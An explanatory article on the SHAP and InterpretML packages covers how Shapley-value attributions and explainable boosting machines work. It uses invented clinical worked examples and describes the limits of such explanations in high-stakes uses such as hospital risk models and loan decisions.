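# SHAP and InterpretML: how they explain high-stakes models and where the explanations fail

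## What SHAP and InterpretML are and what people ask of them

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, and also the name of the open-source Python package that implements it. The method divides each prediction among the model's inputs, giving each input a number for its share. InterpretML is an open-source Python package from Microsoft. It offers several methods for explaining existing models, including SHAP, and also trains models simple enough for a person to read directly.

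### One patient and one prediction

Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients are likely to be back within 30 days of going home. It has the records of several thousand past patients and knows which of them returned. A machine-learning *model* is a procedure that a computer has fitted to such records: it takes in facts about a new patient and puts out a number. The facts are the model's *features*, here age, blood pressure, a blood test of kidney function and the number of hospital stays in the past year. For one 71-year-old woman the model puts out a 24% risk of return, and that number is its *prediction*. (The patient and her figures are invented.)

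An *attribution* is a number that an explanation method assigns to a feature as its share in a prediction. Suppose a model predicts 24% for a patient, and its average prediction over past patients is 10%. The explanation might attribute +8 of the 14 percentage points between them to earlier stays, +5 to age, +3 to a kidney test and −2 to blood pressure. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, calls methods of this form additive because a starting value plus one number per feature adds up to the model's output.

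The woman's list is a *local explanation*, since it covers one case. A *global explanation* covers the model's behaviour over all patients, such as which features weigh most on average or how the predicted risk climbs with age. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that a feature can matter globally and not in a given case, or the other way round. The kidney test might matter little across the hospital, because most patients have a normal result, yet dominate the explanation for the few whose kidneys are failing. SHAP starts with local explanations, which users can pool into global ones. The InterpretML documentation page *Shapley Additive Explanations* notes that the additive form allows this. One common way is to average the size of each feature's attributions over many patients, ignoring the plus and minus signs.

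### Explaining a model afterwards, or building one to be read

If the hospital's model were a sheet of points (two for each earlier stay, one for each decade of age over 50), nobody would need SHAP to understand it. Lundberg and Lee observe that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. But on large datasets, they write, the most accurate models are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret, such as deep neural networks and ensembles (models that combine the outputs of many smaller models). A *black-box model* is one whose internal workings are too complex for a person to understand or are kept secret, as when a vendor sells a hospital predictions without disclosing the formula.

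One of two responses to this is to leave the black box as it is and compute an explanation after training, called a *post-hoc explanation*. SHAP and LIME both do this. LIME, developed by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes altered copies of a case, runs the black-box model on them and fits a simple model that imitates the black box's outputs close to that case. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can then use their knowledge of flu to judge whether to trust the prediction.

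The other response is to train a model that people can read, known in InterpretML as a *glassbox model*. The points sheet and a short decision tree are both examples. InterpretML's main glassbox model is the explainable boosting machine, which adds up learned curves for the features. How readable a glassbox model is depends on its size as well as its type. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that nobody can be expected to follow a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if every weight is visible.

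A post-hoc method produces an explanation that is separate from the model and may not match it. Lundberg and Lee define the explanation as a second, simpler model that approximates the original. A glassbox model is its own explanation, so InterpretML's *Glassbox Models*, another documentation page, calls glassbox explanations "exact" and those of black-box models "generally approximate".

The word "exact" means different things for SHAP and for glassbox models. SHAP's developers advertise a fast exact algorithm for ensembles of decision trees, meaning that it calculates the SHAP values themselves, where other methods only estimate them. Even when calculated correctly, those values are still a summary of a model that may contain hundreds of trees. For a glassbox model, "exact" means that the explanation is true to the model. A points sheet fitted to bad records will still be wrong about patients,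 however easy it is to read.

### Where the two packages come from and what they contain

The rule behind SHAP comes from game theory. In *A Value for n-Person Games*, Shapley (1953) proposed a way to value each player's part in a game where players gain by cooperating. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", meaning the average amount the player adds to a randomly formed group. The Shapley value became a central concept of cooperative game theory, with applications in economics and politics, as Hart (2008) recounts in *Shapley Value*.

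When the rule is applied to a prediction, the features are the players and the model's output is the total they share. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee discussed three earlier methods that did this using Shapley's equations. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME and these three, all produce explanations of the same additive form, and that within this form only the Shapley values satisfy a certain set of conditions. They named the result SHAP and released code for it.

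Nori, Jenkins and colleagues presented Microsoft's package two years later in *InterpretML* (2019). They argued that the field was in its infancy and that every method had pros and cons, so users should be able to run several on the same data and compare them. The package therefore uses the same commands and chart style for all its methods. A recent copy of the project's description in *interpret*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' catalogue of scientific software, lists nine techniques.

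| Technique in InterpretML | Kind | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | Glassbox model | A sum of learned curves |
| APLR (automatic piecewise linear regression) | Glassbox model | A formula made of straight-line pieces |
| Decision tree | Glassbox model | A branching series of tests on features |
| Decision rule list | Glassbox model | If-then rules |
| Linear and logistic regression | Glassbox model | One weight per feature |
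| SHAP Kernel explainer | Post-hoc | SHAP values for any model |
| LIME | Post-hoc | A simple local imitation of the model |
| Morris sensitivity analysis | Post-hoc | How strongly the output reacts when one feature changes at a time |
| Partial dependence | Post-hoc | The average prediction at each value of a feature |

SHAP is wholly post-hoc, while InterpretML contains both post-hoc methods and models that are interpretable by design. InterpretML doesn't have its own version of SHAP. Nori and colleagues made it a principle to use each method's reference code wherever possible, so their package relies on the separate shap and lime packages for SHAP and LIME. Any weakness in SHAP's method is therefore also a weakness of InterpretML's SHAP option, but it doesn't affect a patient's risk read directly from an explainable boosting machine.

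The shap package offers many ways to calculate and plot SHAP values. It has separate explainers for tree models, linear models and deep networks, which make use of the model's structure. It also has general explainers, which are slower but only require that the model can be run. Its charts include a waterfall plot for single cases and a beeswarm plot, which shows each feature's SHAP values over many cases as a swarm of dots.

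Both packages are still changing. SHAP version 0.52.0 came out on 28 May 2026 (*Release notes*, 2026), followed by a release candidate for 0.53. InterpretML reached version 0.7.7 on 14 March 2026. Some changes affect the values the packages report. A March 2025 release of SHAP corrected wrong SHAP values for cases with missing data in tree models from newer versions of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. Hospital records often have missing data, so reports of SHAP analyses of clinical models should give the version used.

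### Four questions that people bring to an explanation

The hospital's staff may look at the list of four attributions with quite different things in mind.

**Which features mattered to the model?** This question is the closest to what SHAP computes. According to its home page, InterpretML also finds the top features, for the model overall and for a single prediction. The answer describes only the model. If the model relies heavily on age, a good explanation ranks age near the top, whether or not that reliance is sensible.

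**What would change the prediction?** The direct way to find out is to change a feature's value and run the model again, which InterpretML's home page calls what-if analysis. SHAP attributions are a poor guide to what happens when one feature changes. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for any patient with a poor kidney result, very low blood pressure, or both, and 10% for everybody else. When a patient with both is compared to a patient with neither, SHAP divides the extra 20 points fairly, giving ten to each feature. A doctor might conclude that with normal blood pressure the predicted risk would be 20%, but it would still be 30% because the kidney result is enough by itself.

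**Does the model use something it should not?** Sometimes the concern is a technical mistake. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model trained on it would look accurate in testing but be useless on new patients, and an explanation that listed "patient ID" would make the problem obvious. In their own example, a classifier sorted online postings into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of the test postings right. LIME's explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

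These are good examples of what an explanation can do, but they are easy cases because anyone can see that an ID number has no place in a diagnosis. Discrimination is harder to detect. InterpretML's *Getting Started* guide, which uses a model of people's incomes, suggests checking the "Race" and "Gender" features for bias that the model may have learned. That works only if the model has those features. If it has only a postcode, and postcodes in the city are correlated with race, the explanation will list the postcode, and the reader has to know that it can act as a proxy for race.

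**What causes the disease?** Clinicians and researchers have good reason to ask this, but they cannot learn the answer from the attributions. In the invented case, the largest share, +8, belongs to earlier hospital stays. Deleting those stays from the woman's record would not make her healthier, because they are a sign of how ill she has been. The kidney test is less clear. Her kidneys may be what will bring her back to the hospital, or a poor result may just be common among people with weak hearts, and the attribution could be +3 either way. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values entirely by the model's expected output when some features are known and others are not. They also say that interpreting a model "supports understanding of the process being modeled", which a hopeful reader could take as a promise about causes, but nothing in their definition concerns what would happen to a patient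 under treatment. To learn that, researchers need a trial, or at least explicit assumptions about what influences what.

Evidence that answers one of these questions does not answer the others. Even if an experiment showed that SHAP ranks features in exactly the order in which a model relies on them, doctors would have no grounds for choosing a treatment from the ranking, because SHAP does not identify causes. Presenting its output as a list of causes would be the presenter's mistake, not a flaw in the calculation.

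### What makes a use high-stakes

It is more useful to define high-stakes uses of a model by their consequences than by sector. A use is high-stakes when people act on the prediction and a wrong one can do somebody serious harm that is hard to undo. Nori and colleagues name healthcare, finance and the courts as high-risk applications, but hospitals also use models for low-stakes tasks such as ordering bed linen. Medical diagnosis is high-stakes, and Ribeiro and colleagues write that nobody can act on its predictions in blind faith, since the results may be catastrophic.

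The hospital might use its model to decide who gets a nurse's visit in the week after discharge. If the model puts a patient's risk at 5% when it should be 40%, nobody visits, and the patient may deteriorate at home. An explanation is supposed to help by letting a doctor notice that the 5% rests on a mistyped kidney result, for example. It can also do harm if the doctor sees a list of plausible reasons and accepts a number she would otherwise have questioned.

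A bank might turn down a mortgage because a model predicts that the applicant will default. The applicant loses the house, and the law may require the bank to give reasons. If the bank takes those reasons from a list of attributions, it explains what mattered to the model, but the applicant probably wants to know what would get the loan approved next time. He may pay off the debt at the top of the list and still be refused when he reapplies, for the same reason that normal blood pressure did not help the patient with the poor kidney result.

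## How SHAP calculates a feature's contribution

SHAP starts from a model's average prediction and reveals a patient's features one at a time until it reaches the prediction for that patient. SHAP credits each feature with the change in the expected output when that feature is revealed. That change depends on which features came before, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders.

### A model with two features

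Take an invented model that predicts a patient's risk of needing intensive care, in percent, from two yes-or-no features:

risk = 10 + 20a + 10b + 20ab

Here a is 1 if the patient has low blood oxygen and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if the patient is over 65 and 0 otherwise. A patient with neither has a risk of 10%. Low oxygen alone raises it to 30%, being over 65 alone raises it to 20%, and the two together raise it to 60%, because the last term adds another 20 percentage points when both are present. An effect that features have only in combination is an *interaction*.

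SHAP also needs *background data*, a sample of cases that it uses to fill in values for the features it treats as absent. Suppose that half the patients in this sample have low oxygen, that half are over 65, and that the two are independent. The four kinds of patient are then equally common, and the average prediction is 30%.

A patient over 65 with low oxygen has an expected risk of 45% if only her oxygen is known, halfway between the 30% for younger patients with low oxygen and the 60% for older ones. If only her age is known, her expected risk is 40%, halfway between 20% and 60%. If both are known, it is the model's prediction for her, 60%.

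| Order | Low oxygen adds | Age over 65 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen first | 15 (from 30 to 45) | 15 (from 45 to 60) |
| Age first | 20 (from 40 to 60) | 10 (from 30 to 40) |
| Average, the SHAP value | 17.5 | 12.5 |

The two SHAP values sum to 30, which is the distance from the average prediction to hers.

### The formula

Shapley's rule does the same for any number of features. In a model with $d$ features, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is

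$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all features, and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, including the empty group. The *value function* $v$ assigns the model an output when only some features are known. In the example, $v$ is 30 for the empty group, 45 for oxygen alone, 40 for age alone and 60 for both. The square bracket is what feature $i$ adds to the output once the features in $S$ are known, and the sum runs over every possible $S$.

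The fraction weights each group $S$ by the share of feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Of the $d!$ possible orders, $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!$ meet this condition, where $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$ and the exclamation mark means a factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1). With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each of the two groups with one feature, and 1/3 for the group with two. Each group size gets the same total weight.

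Lundberg and Lee define $v$ as the model's expected output given the known features. In the example, there is only one way to calculate this expected output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that the two usual ways of filling in absent features agree only when the features are independent, so in real medical data the SHAP values also depend on which one is used.

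### Why this rule and not another

Many other rules would also fully divide the 30 points between oxygen and age. For example, a rule could credit each feature with what it adds when oxygen comes first and age second, and ignore the reverse order. Game theorists single out Shapley's rule because it is the only one that combines four particular properties.

The first property is *efficiency*, which means that the attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. A doctor who adds a patient's attributions to the average predicted risk gets that patient's predicted risk. SHAP must therefore credit the whole difference to individual features, even any part that comes from a combination of them.

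*Symmetry* means that two features get the same attribution if they add the same amount to every group of the other features. The *null player* property means that a feature gets zero attribution if it never changes the output, whichever other features are known. For example, if the patient's bed number has no effect on $v$, it gets no share of her risk.

Under *linearity*, adding or averaging the predictions of two models adds or averages their SHAP values. Suppose a hospital averages two models' predictions for the same patient. If age gets 8 points in one model and 4 in the other, it gets 6 in the combined model, provided the SHAP calculations all use the same background data.

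The two-feature example shows why these properties determine the contributions uniquely. Revealing oxygen alone adds 15 points, revealing age alone adds 10, and revealing both adds 30, which is 5 more than the first two combined. The value function is therefore a starting value plus three parts. Only oxygen matters in the first part, so age is a null player there and oxygen gets all 15 points. Likewise, age gets all 10 points of the second part. The last 5 points appear only when both features are known, so symmetry gives 2.5 to each. By linearity, the contributions from each part can be added, which again gives 17.5 points for oxygen and 12.5 for age. A proof for any number of features splits the value function in the same way.

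Lundberg and Lee reach the same rule from a slightly different set of conditions. Their *local accuracy* is the same as efficiency, and their *missingness* requires that a feature missing from the original input gets an attribution of zero. Their third condition, *consistency*, requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, the feature's attribution does not fall.

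*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows that the Saabas method, which was in use at the time, violates consistency. The paper compares two trees. The first predicts 80 for a patient with fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The second adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, so cough matters more and its attribution should not fall. The Saabas method follows the patient's path through the tree and gives each feature the change in expected output at its split, so it uses only one ordering of the features. For a patient with both symptoms, it lowers cough's attribution from 40 in the first tree to 25 in the second, while cough's SHAP value rises from 30 to 35.

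The paper also reports a study of 34 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They saw the first tree and divided the patient's 60 points above the average between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also what SHAP gives. This supports SHAP's division as a natural one when people can see the whole model. It is weak evidence about models with hundreds of trees, because nobody has an intuitive answer to compare with SHAP's.

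Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof also assumes a given way of representing absent features, and it applies only if an explanation must have all of the properties. A doctor might prefer an explanation that reports the effect of a combination of features without dividing it among them, and efficiency and symmetry don't help with that.

### Where the interaction goes

The list "low oxygen +17.5, age over 65 +12.5" doesn't show that the model adds 20 points only when both features are present. Because SHAP values are linear, explaining each term of the model separately reveals this interaction. The term 20a averages 10 over the background patients and is 20 for this patient, so it gives 10 points to oxygen. Similarly, 10b gives 5 points to age. The joint term 20ab averages 5 and is 20 for this patient, so the two features split the 15-point difference equally and get 7.5 each. Oxygen's 17.5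 is therefore 10 points of its own plus 7.5 from the interaction, and age's 12.5 is 5 of its own plus 7.5 from the interaction.

A reader cannot recover these parts from the list of SHAP values. A second model, risk = 35a + 25b, has no interaction but gives the same average prediction (30%), the same prediction for this patient (60%) and the same SHAP values for her (17.5 and 12.5). But if her oxygen returned to normal, the first model would predict 20% and the second 25%. For a patient with neither feature, the first predicts 10% and the second 0%.

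The interaction does leave a trace across many patients. These are the SHAP values that the first model gives to all four kinds:

| Patient | Predicted risk | Oxygen | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen, over 65 | 60% | +17.5 | +12.5 |
| Low oxygen, 65 or under | 30% | +12.5 | −12.5 |
| Normal oxygen, over 65 | 20% | −17.5 | +7.5 |
| Normal oxygen, 65 or under | 10% | −12.5 | −7.5 |

Low oxygen gets a SHAP value of 17.5 in an older patient and 12.5 in a younger one. In the second model, it would get 17.5 in both. A *dependence plot* charts one feature's SHAP values against that feature's values over many cases. If the same feature value gets different SHAP values in different cases, the dots spread vertically. Lundberg and colleagues drew a dependence plot for systolic blood pressure in a model of survival and coloured each dot by the person's age. High blood pressure raised the predicted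 risk of death more in younger people than in older people.

They also defined *SHAP interaction values*, which measure the effect of each pair of features separately. In the example, the pair gets 5 points, oxygen gets 15 and age gets 10. The pair gets 5 rather than 20 because half the background patients have each feature, so the average effects of oxygen and age already include most of the joint term. The shap package computes these values for tree models, and the separate shapiq package can also compute interactions for those models. The usual list of one number per feature doesn't include these values.

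### Calculating the values for a real model

Each feature can be known or unknown, so $d$ features form $2^d$ groups. Two features form 4 groups, ten form 1,024, and thirty form more than a billion. For each group, the software has to fill in the unknown features from the background data, usually by running the model once for every background case.

The amount of computation grows quickly even for small models. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained 9,000 cases from a credit dataset with ten features, using 1,024 groups of features and 100 background cases. This required more than 900 million model outputs and took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per case.

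The shap package's exact explainer goes through every group of features, and the SHAP documentation recommends it for models with fewer than about 15 features that differ from the background. For models with more features, users need a method that tries only some of the groups or one that uses the model's structure.

**Kernel SHAP**, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works for any model and turns the calculation into a regression. It switches features on and off in different combinations and records the model's output for each. It then fits a formula consisting of a starting value plus one number for every feature that is on. LIME fits a similar formula, but with weights that its developers chose by judgement. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights for which the fitted numbers are the Shapley values. A group $S$ gets the weight

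$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

where the term in tall brackets is the number of groups of that size. With ten features, a group of one or nine gets a weight of 0.1, and a group of five gets about 0.0014, which is 70 times less. Small groups show what a feature does almost alone, and large ones show what is lost when it is missing. For the empty and the full group the weight is infinite, which forces the formula to start at the average prediction and end at the patient's.

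In the two-feature example, oxygen alone adds 15 points and age alone adds 10, but their contributions must sum to 30. Because both groups have the same weight, splitting the missing 5 points equally gives the smallest error. The contributions are again 17.5 for oxygen and 12.5 for age.

With many features, Kernel SHAP fits the formula to a random sample of groups, so its values are estimates. The SHAP documentation gives the default number of evaluations as 2,048 plus twice the number of features, which is enough to try every group for up to 11 features. Since version 0.47, Kernel SHAP has also kept only the top ten features by default. In a model with 40 features, at least 30 then get a value of zero, even though some of them may affect the prediction. The remaining values must still sum to the full difference, so they include whatever the dropped features contributed.

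**Permutation sampling** also works for any model and is closer to the worked example. It reveals the features in a random order, then in the reverse of that order. With two features, one round covers both possible orders and gives the exact answer. According to the SHAP documentation, it is also exact for models with more features if they interact only in pairs. Each feature in a pair comes last once, so each gets half of the joint effect. One round is not enough when three features interact. The whole joint effect goes to whichever of them comes last, which is the third in the forward order and the first in the reverse order, so the middle one gets nothing. Averaging over many random orders gradually corrects this.

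One round takes 2 × (d + 1) model evaluations for each background case, where d is the number of features. A model with 40 features and 100 background cases therefore needs 8,200 evaluations per patient for one round and 82,000 for ten. According to SHAP's *Permutation explainer* page, the values sum exactly to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, however few rounds the user runs. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the individual values are correct.

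**Tree SHAP** avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees. Suppose the intensive-care model is a tree that tests oxygen first and then age. At each test, the calculation follows the patient's branch if the feature is known, and otherwise follows both branches, weighted by the share of training cases that went each way. For a patient with low oxygen and unknown age, the 30% and 60% predictions get equal weight, so they average to the 45% from before.

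Repeating this for every group would be no faster than the exact explainer. Lundberg and colleagues found a way to send all the groups down the tree at once. At each branch, the algorithm tracks what proportion of the groups of each size would arrive there, because the Shapley weights depend on group size. At each leaf, it calculates the contributions of the features tested along the path. It then adds up the results over all leaves and trees, which is valid because Shapley values are linear.

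The number of steps is then proportional to the number of trees times the number of leaves per tree times the square of the trees' depth. It doesn't depend on the total number of features, because only the features tested on the way to a leaf can affect whether an input reaches it. For a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, this is about a hundred million steps, while the direct method would need more than 10^36. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining one prediction of such a model took 0.08 seconds.

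They also tested how well SHAP values identify influential features. Their model rated the sentiment of tweets about airlines from the words they contained. In each of 2,928 test tweets, they found the word with the most negative attribution and replaced its value with the value from another tweet chosen at random. The model's ratings rose more when they chose the word using SHAP values than when they used any of four other methods. However, the test favors SHAP, because SHAP simulates a feature's absence in nearly the same way, by replacing its value with values from other cases.

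**Neural networks** have no comparable shortcut to exact values. Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activity for a case with its activity for a reference input and passes the differences back layer by layer. Lundberg and Lee calculate SHAP values for the simple parts of the network and chain them together, approximating the connections between them as linear. Their original version used the average input as its only reference. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) replaced this with comparisons to many background cases. The SHAP documentation recommends using 100 to 1,000 background cases, since the running time grows in proportion to their number.

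The package's other method for neural networks, expected gradients, measures how sensitive the output is to each feature at random points between the patient and random background cases. According to the SHAP documentation, it takes 200 samples by default, and the sum of the values approaches the correct total as the number of samples grows.

| Method | Models | Are the values exact? | What is random |
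|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Any, with few features | Yes | Nothing |
| Kernel SHAP | Any | Only if it tries every group and keeps every feature | The groups it samples |
| Permutation sampling | Any | Only if features interact in pairs at most | The orders |
| Tree SHAP | Tree models | Yes | Nothing |
| Deep SHAP | Neural networks | No | Nothing |
| Expected gradients | Neural networks | No | The background cases and the points in between |

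"Nothing" in the last column applies only if the background data stay the same. If an analyst draws a new random sample as background, even an exact method can return different values, and Hwang and colleagues found that repeated runs can change which feature ranks first. The package selects a method if the user doesn't name one, so readers can't tell from "we computed SHAP values" whether chance affected the results.

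### Percentage points and log-odds

SHAP values have the same unit as the output they explain, which for many clinical models is not a percentage. According to the SHAP documentation, the values are in probabilities for a random forest from scikit-learn, but in *log-odds* by default for a classifier from XGBoost, another popular package for tree models.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 60% risk has odds of 1.5. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here 0.41. A 50% risk has log-odds of 0, and smaller risks have negative log-odds. The same change in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts. Adding 1 raises a 50% risk to 73%, but raises a 1% risk to only 2.7%.

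If the intensive-care model's four predictions are converted to log-odds, their average is −1.01, and the SHAP values for the older patient with low oxygen are 0.84 for oxygen and 0.57 for age. These sum to 1.41, which is the distance from −1.01 to the patient's 0.41, apart from rounding. The starting point is now a risk of 27% rather than 30%, because that is what log-odds of −1.01 correspond to. Oxygen's 0.84 has no fixed equivalent in percentage points, since it adds 19 points when applied to the average and 21 when applied after age. Only the total has a fixed equivalent, so users should add up the values before converting them.

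In this example, oxygen ranks first in either unit, but with more features or other background data, the ranking can differ between units. Interactions also depend on the unit. A model whose effects simply add up in log-odds will have interactions in percent, because the same step in log-odds changes the probability more for a patient near 50% than for one near 1%. The tree explainer can work in probabilities on request, but only with one of its two ways of filling in absent features. If a chart labels its axis only "SHAP value", without a unit, doctors can't judge whether 0.84 is a lot.

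### From single patients to an importance chart

The usual global importance chart shows the average of the absolute SHAP values, because positive and negative values cancel out in a plain average. In the table of four patients, oxygen's values are +17.5, +12.5, −17.5 and −12.5, which average to zero, as do the values for age. The average absolute value is 15 for oxygen and 10 for age.

Packages for tree models had importance measures before SHAP. One, called gain, adds up how much each feature's splits reduce the model's error, and another counts each feature's splits. Lundberg and colleagues applied both to the second of their fever-and-cough trees, in which cough matters more. Neither measure ranked cough above fever, but the average size of the SHAP values did. So did a third measure, which shuffles a feature's values between cases and records how much the error grows.

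Averaging the size of a feature's contributions across patients combines how strong its effect is with how many patients it affects. Suppose a rare blood disorder adds 20 points to the predicted risk of one patient in 100, while another feature adds one point for half of all patients, and neither interacts with other features. The disorder's average is 0.4 and the other feature's is 0.5. The chart therefore ranks the disorder lower, although it has a far larger effect on the prediction for each patient who has it.

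The beeswarm plot, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced as the summary plot, keeps this information. It sorts the features by the same total but draws one dot per person, coloured by whether the feature's value is high or low. They made one for a survival model with 14 features, trained on 9,932 people from a US health survey who were followed for up to 20 years. Age ranked first, and predicted risk rose smoothly with it. Systolic blood pressure had a large effect for only a minority, who appear as a long tail of dots to the right. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) presents combining local explanations as a way to show a model's overall structure while staying faithful to single cases. The beeswarm plot does this because it shows every case, which a bar chart of averages doesn't.

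The long tails in the plot show only that the model predicts a higher risk of death for people with extreme measurements. Lundberg and colleagues interpret them as showing that such measurements "can significantly raise your risk of death".

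## How InterpretML builds a model that can be read directly

InterpretML's main glassbox model, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), makes a prediction by adding up one learned curve per feature and a limited number of terms for pairs of features. Users can look at every curve and pair term. Most models don't calculate predictions in separate pieces like this, so SHAP has to divide up the finished prediction.

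### From straight lines to curves

The EBM comes from an older family of *additive models*, whose output is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature. In a linear regression, the terms are straight lines, so every extra year of age adds the same amount. The statisticians Hastie and Tibshirani replaced the lines with curves in the late 1980s, according to *Explanation & Interpretability* (Caruana, 2020), a lecture by one of InterpretML's developers. In their *generalized additive model* (GAM), predicted risk can stay flat until age 60 and climb steeply after 80.

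The EBM's formula adds terms for pairs:

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

$E[y]$ is the expected outcome, which is the probability of "yes" when the outcome is yes or no. The link function $g$ converts it to the scale on which the terms add up, here log-odds. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the same for every patient, $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$, and $f_{jk}$ is a surface that gives a value for each combination of values of features $j$ and $k$.

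### Training an EBM step by step

The software first sorts each feature's values into bins. By default, it uses up to 1,024 bins per feature, with about the same number of cases in each, according to *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, InterpretML's reference page for EBMs that predict a quantity. Missing values get their own bin, so a missing blood pressure reading can have its own effect on the prediction.

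The software then uses *boosting*, which means adding many small trees that each correct some of the error left by earlier trees. Suppose an EBM predicts days in hospital, the average stay is six days, and a third of the patients are over 65. The model starts by predicting six days for everyone. The first tree is limited to age and a single cut, say at 65. On average, the older patients stayed two days longer than predicted and the younger ones one day less. The software multiplies these corrections by a learning rate of 0.04, so the tree adds 0.08 days for patients over 65 and subtracts 0.04 for the rest. The next tree does the same with blood pressure, using the errors that remain. After the last feature, the software returns to age.

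Nori and colleagues chose this rotation and the tiny steps so that the order of the features would not matter. If the model fitted age fully before moving to the other features, it would also attribute to age the effects of anything that tends to come with it, such as poor kidney function.

InterpretML stopped using pure rotation by default in February 2024, although its general description of the algorithm, *Explainable Boosting Machine*, still includes only the rotation. The software now takes ten "greedy" steps for each step of the rotation, each time updating the feature with the largest expected improvement. According to InterpretML, this may change the learned curves. Two hospitals that train an EBM on the same records with different versions of the package could therefore get different curves for blood pressure.

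The software holds out 15% of the cases and stops boosting when its predictions for them have not improved for 100 rounds. Each tree on age is a single step up or down at some age, so together the trees form a staircase with one height per bin, which is the age curve. The software needs only the heights to make predictions, so it can replace thousands of trees with a table. XGBoost also adds up thousands of trees, but each of its trees can mix several features, so they can't be reduced to one table per feature.

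InterpretML adds pairs of features last. With 20 features, there are 190 possible pairs, too many to include or to read. According to Caruana, the software freezes the single-feature curves, calculates the errors they leave, and uses a quick heuristic called FAST to rank the pairs by how well they match those errors. By default, it keeps 0.9 times as many pairs as there are features, or 18 in this case. It fits them with the same kind of boosting, using at most 64 bins per feature. Each tree uses two features and, according to SelfExplainML's *Explainable Boosting Machines*, cuts one of them once and the other twice.

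The software runs this process 16 times, holding out a different random part of the data each time, and averages the 16 sets of curves. The spread among them gives the error bars on InterpretML's charts. A doctor who saw wide bars above age 95 would have reason to distrust the curve there, which rests on few patients. Narrow bars can make a curve look more reliable than it is, because any two of the 16 copies share most of their patients and all of their settings. If the hospital recorded blood pressure wrongly for a year, for example, all 16 copies would learn from the error.

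The settings also differ between editions of the software. The R version, documented in *Package {interpret}* (Jenkins, Nori and colleagues, 2026), uses 255 bins by default. Readers can't reproduce the curves from a clinical paper that reports "an EBM" without its version and settings.

### One prediction by hand

A hypothetical EBM predicts a patient's risk of returning to hospital within 30 days. For a 74-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 92, it looks up four numbers and adds them.

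| Term | Log-odds | Running total | Running total as a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.0 | −2.0 | 12% |
| Age 74 | +0.7 | −1.3 | 21% |
| Blood pressure 92 | +0.3 | −1.0 | 27% |
| Age 74 with blood pressure 92 | +0.2 | −0.8 | 31% |

The last conversion is 1/(1 + e^0.8), or about 0.31. As with SHAP values in log-odds, only the total converts to a fixed number of percentage points.

The model calculates its prediction from these four numbers alone. According to InterpretML's documentation, the terms in the explanation plus the intercept, after conversion, equal the output of the model's prediction command. A doctor could therefore calculate the same 31% from the printed tables with a pocket calculator. The explanation needs no background data, random sample of feature groups or second model that imitates the first.

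The tables also show exactly what the model would predict if one feature changed, while SHAP values are a poor guide to this. Suppose that at a normal blood pressure the single term is −0.1 and the pair term for a 74-year-old is 0. The total becomes −2.0 + 0.7 − 0.1 = −1.4, a risk of 20%. The doctor has to look up both terms that involve blood pressure, because subtracting only the +0.3 would give 25%.

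Since the tables are the model, staff can also edit them. InterpretML has commands for deleting a term, scaling it or forcing a curve to go only up or only down. InterpretML's guidance is to force the direction after training, because if a feature is constrained during training, the boosting algorithm can compensate with a correlated feature, which hides the problem. The command changes only the feature's own curve, so if the predicted risk must never fall as blood pressure drops, blood pressure must also stay out of every pair.

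### What SHAP returns for an additive model

SHAP can explain an EBM like any other model, and if the EBM has no pair terms, SHAP recovers its feature curves. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved this for interventional SHAP, which fills in absent features without regard to the known ones.

The reason is easy to see in the example if the pair term is left out. Before the patient's age is known, the age term counts at its average over the background data. Revealing that he is 74 replaces that average with the value at 74. Nothing else in the sum changes, because no other term involves age, so age contributes the same amount in every order:

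$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\text{average of } f_j \text{ over the background data}$$

If the age curve averages zero over the background patients, age's SHAP value is +0.7, exactly its term in the model, even when the features are strongly correlated. Observational SHAP, which fills in absent features with values that are likely given the known ones, returns the terms only when the features are independent. When they are correlated, learning the man's age also changes his likely blood pressure, and age's SHAP value reflects that change too.

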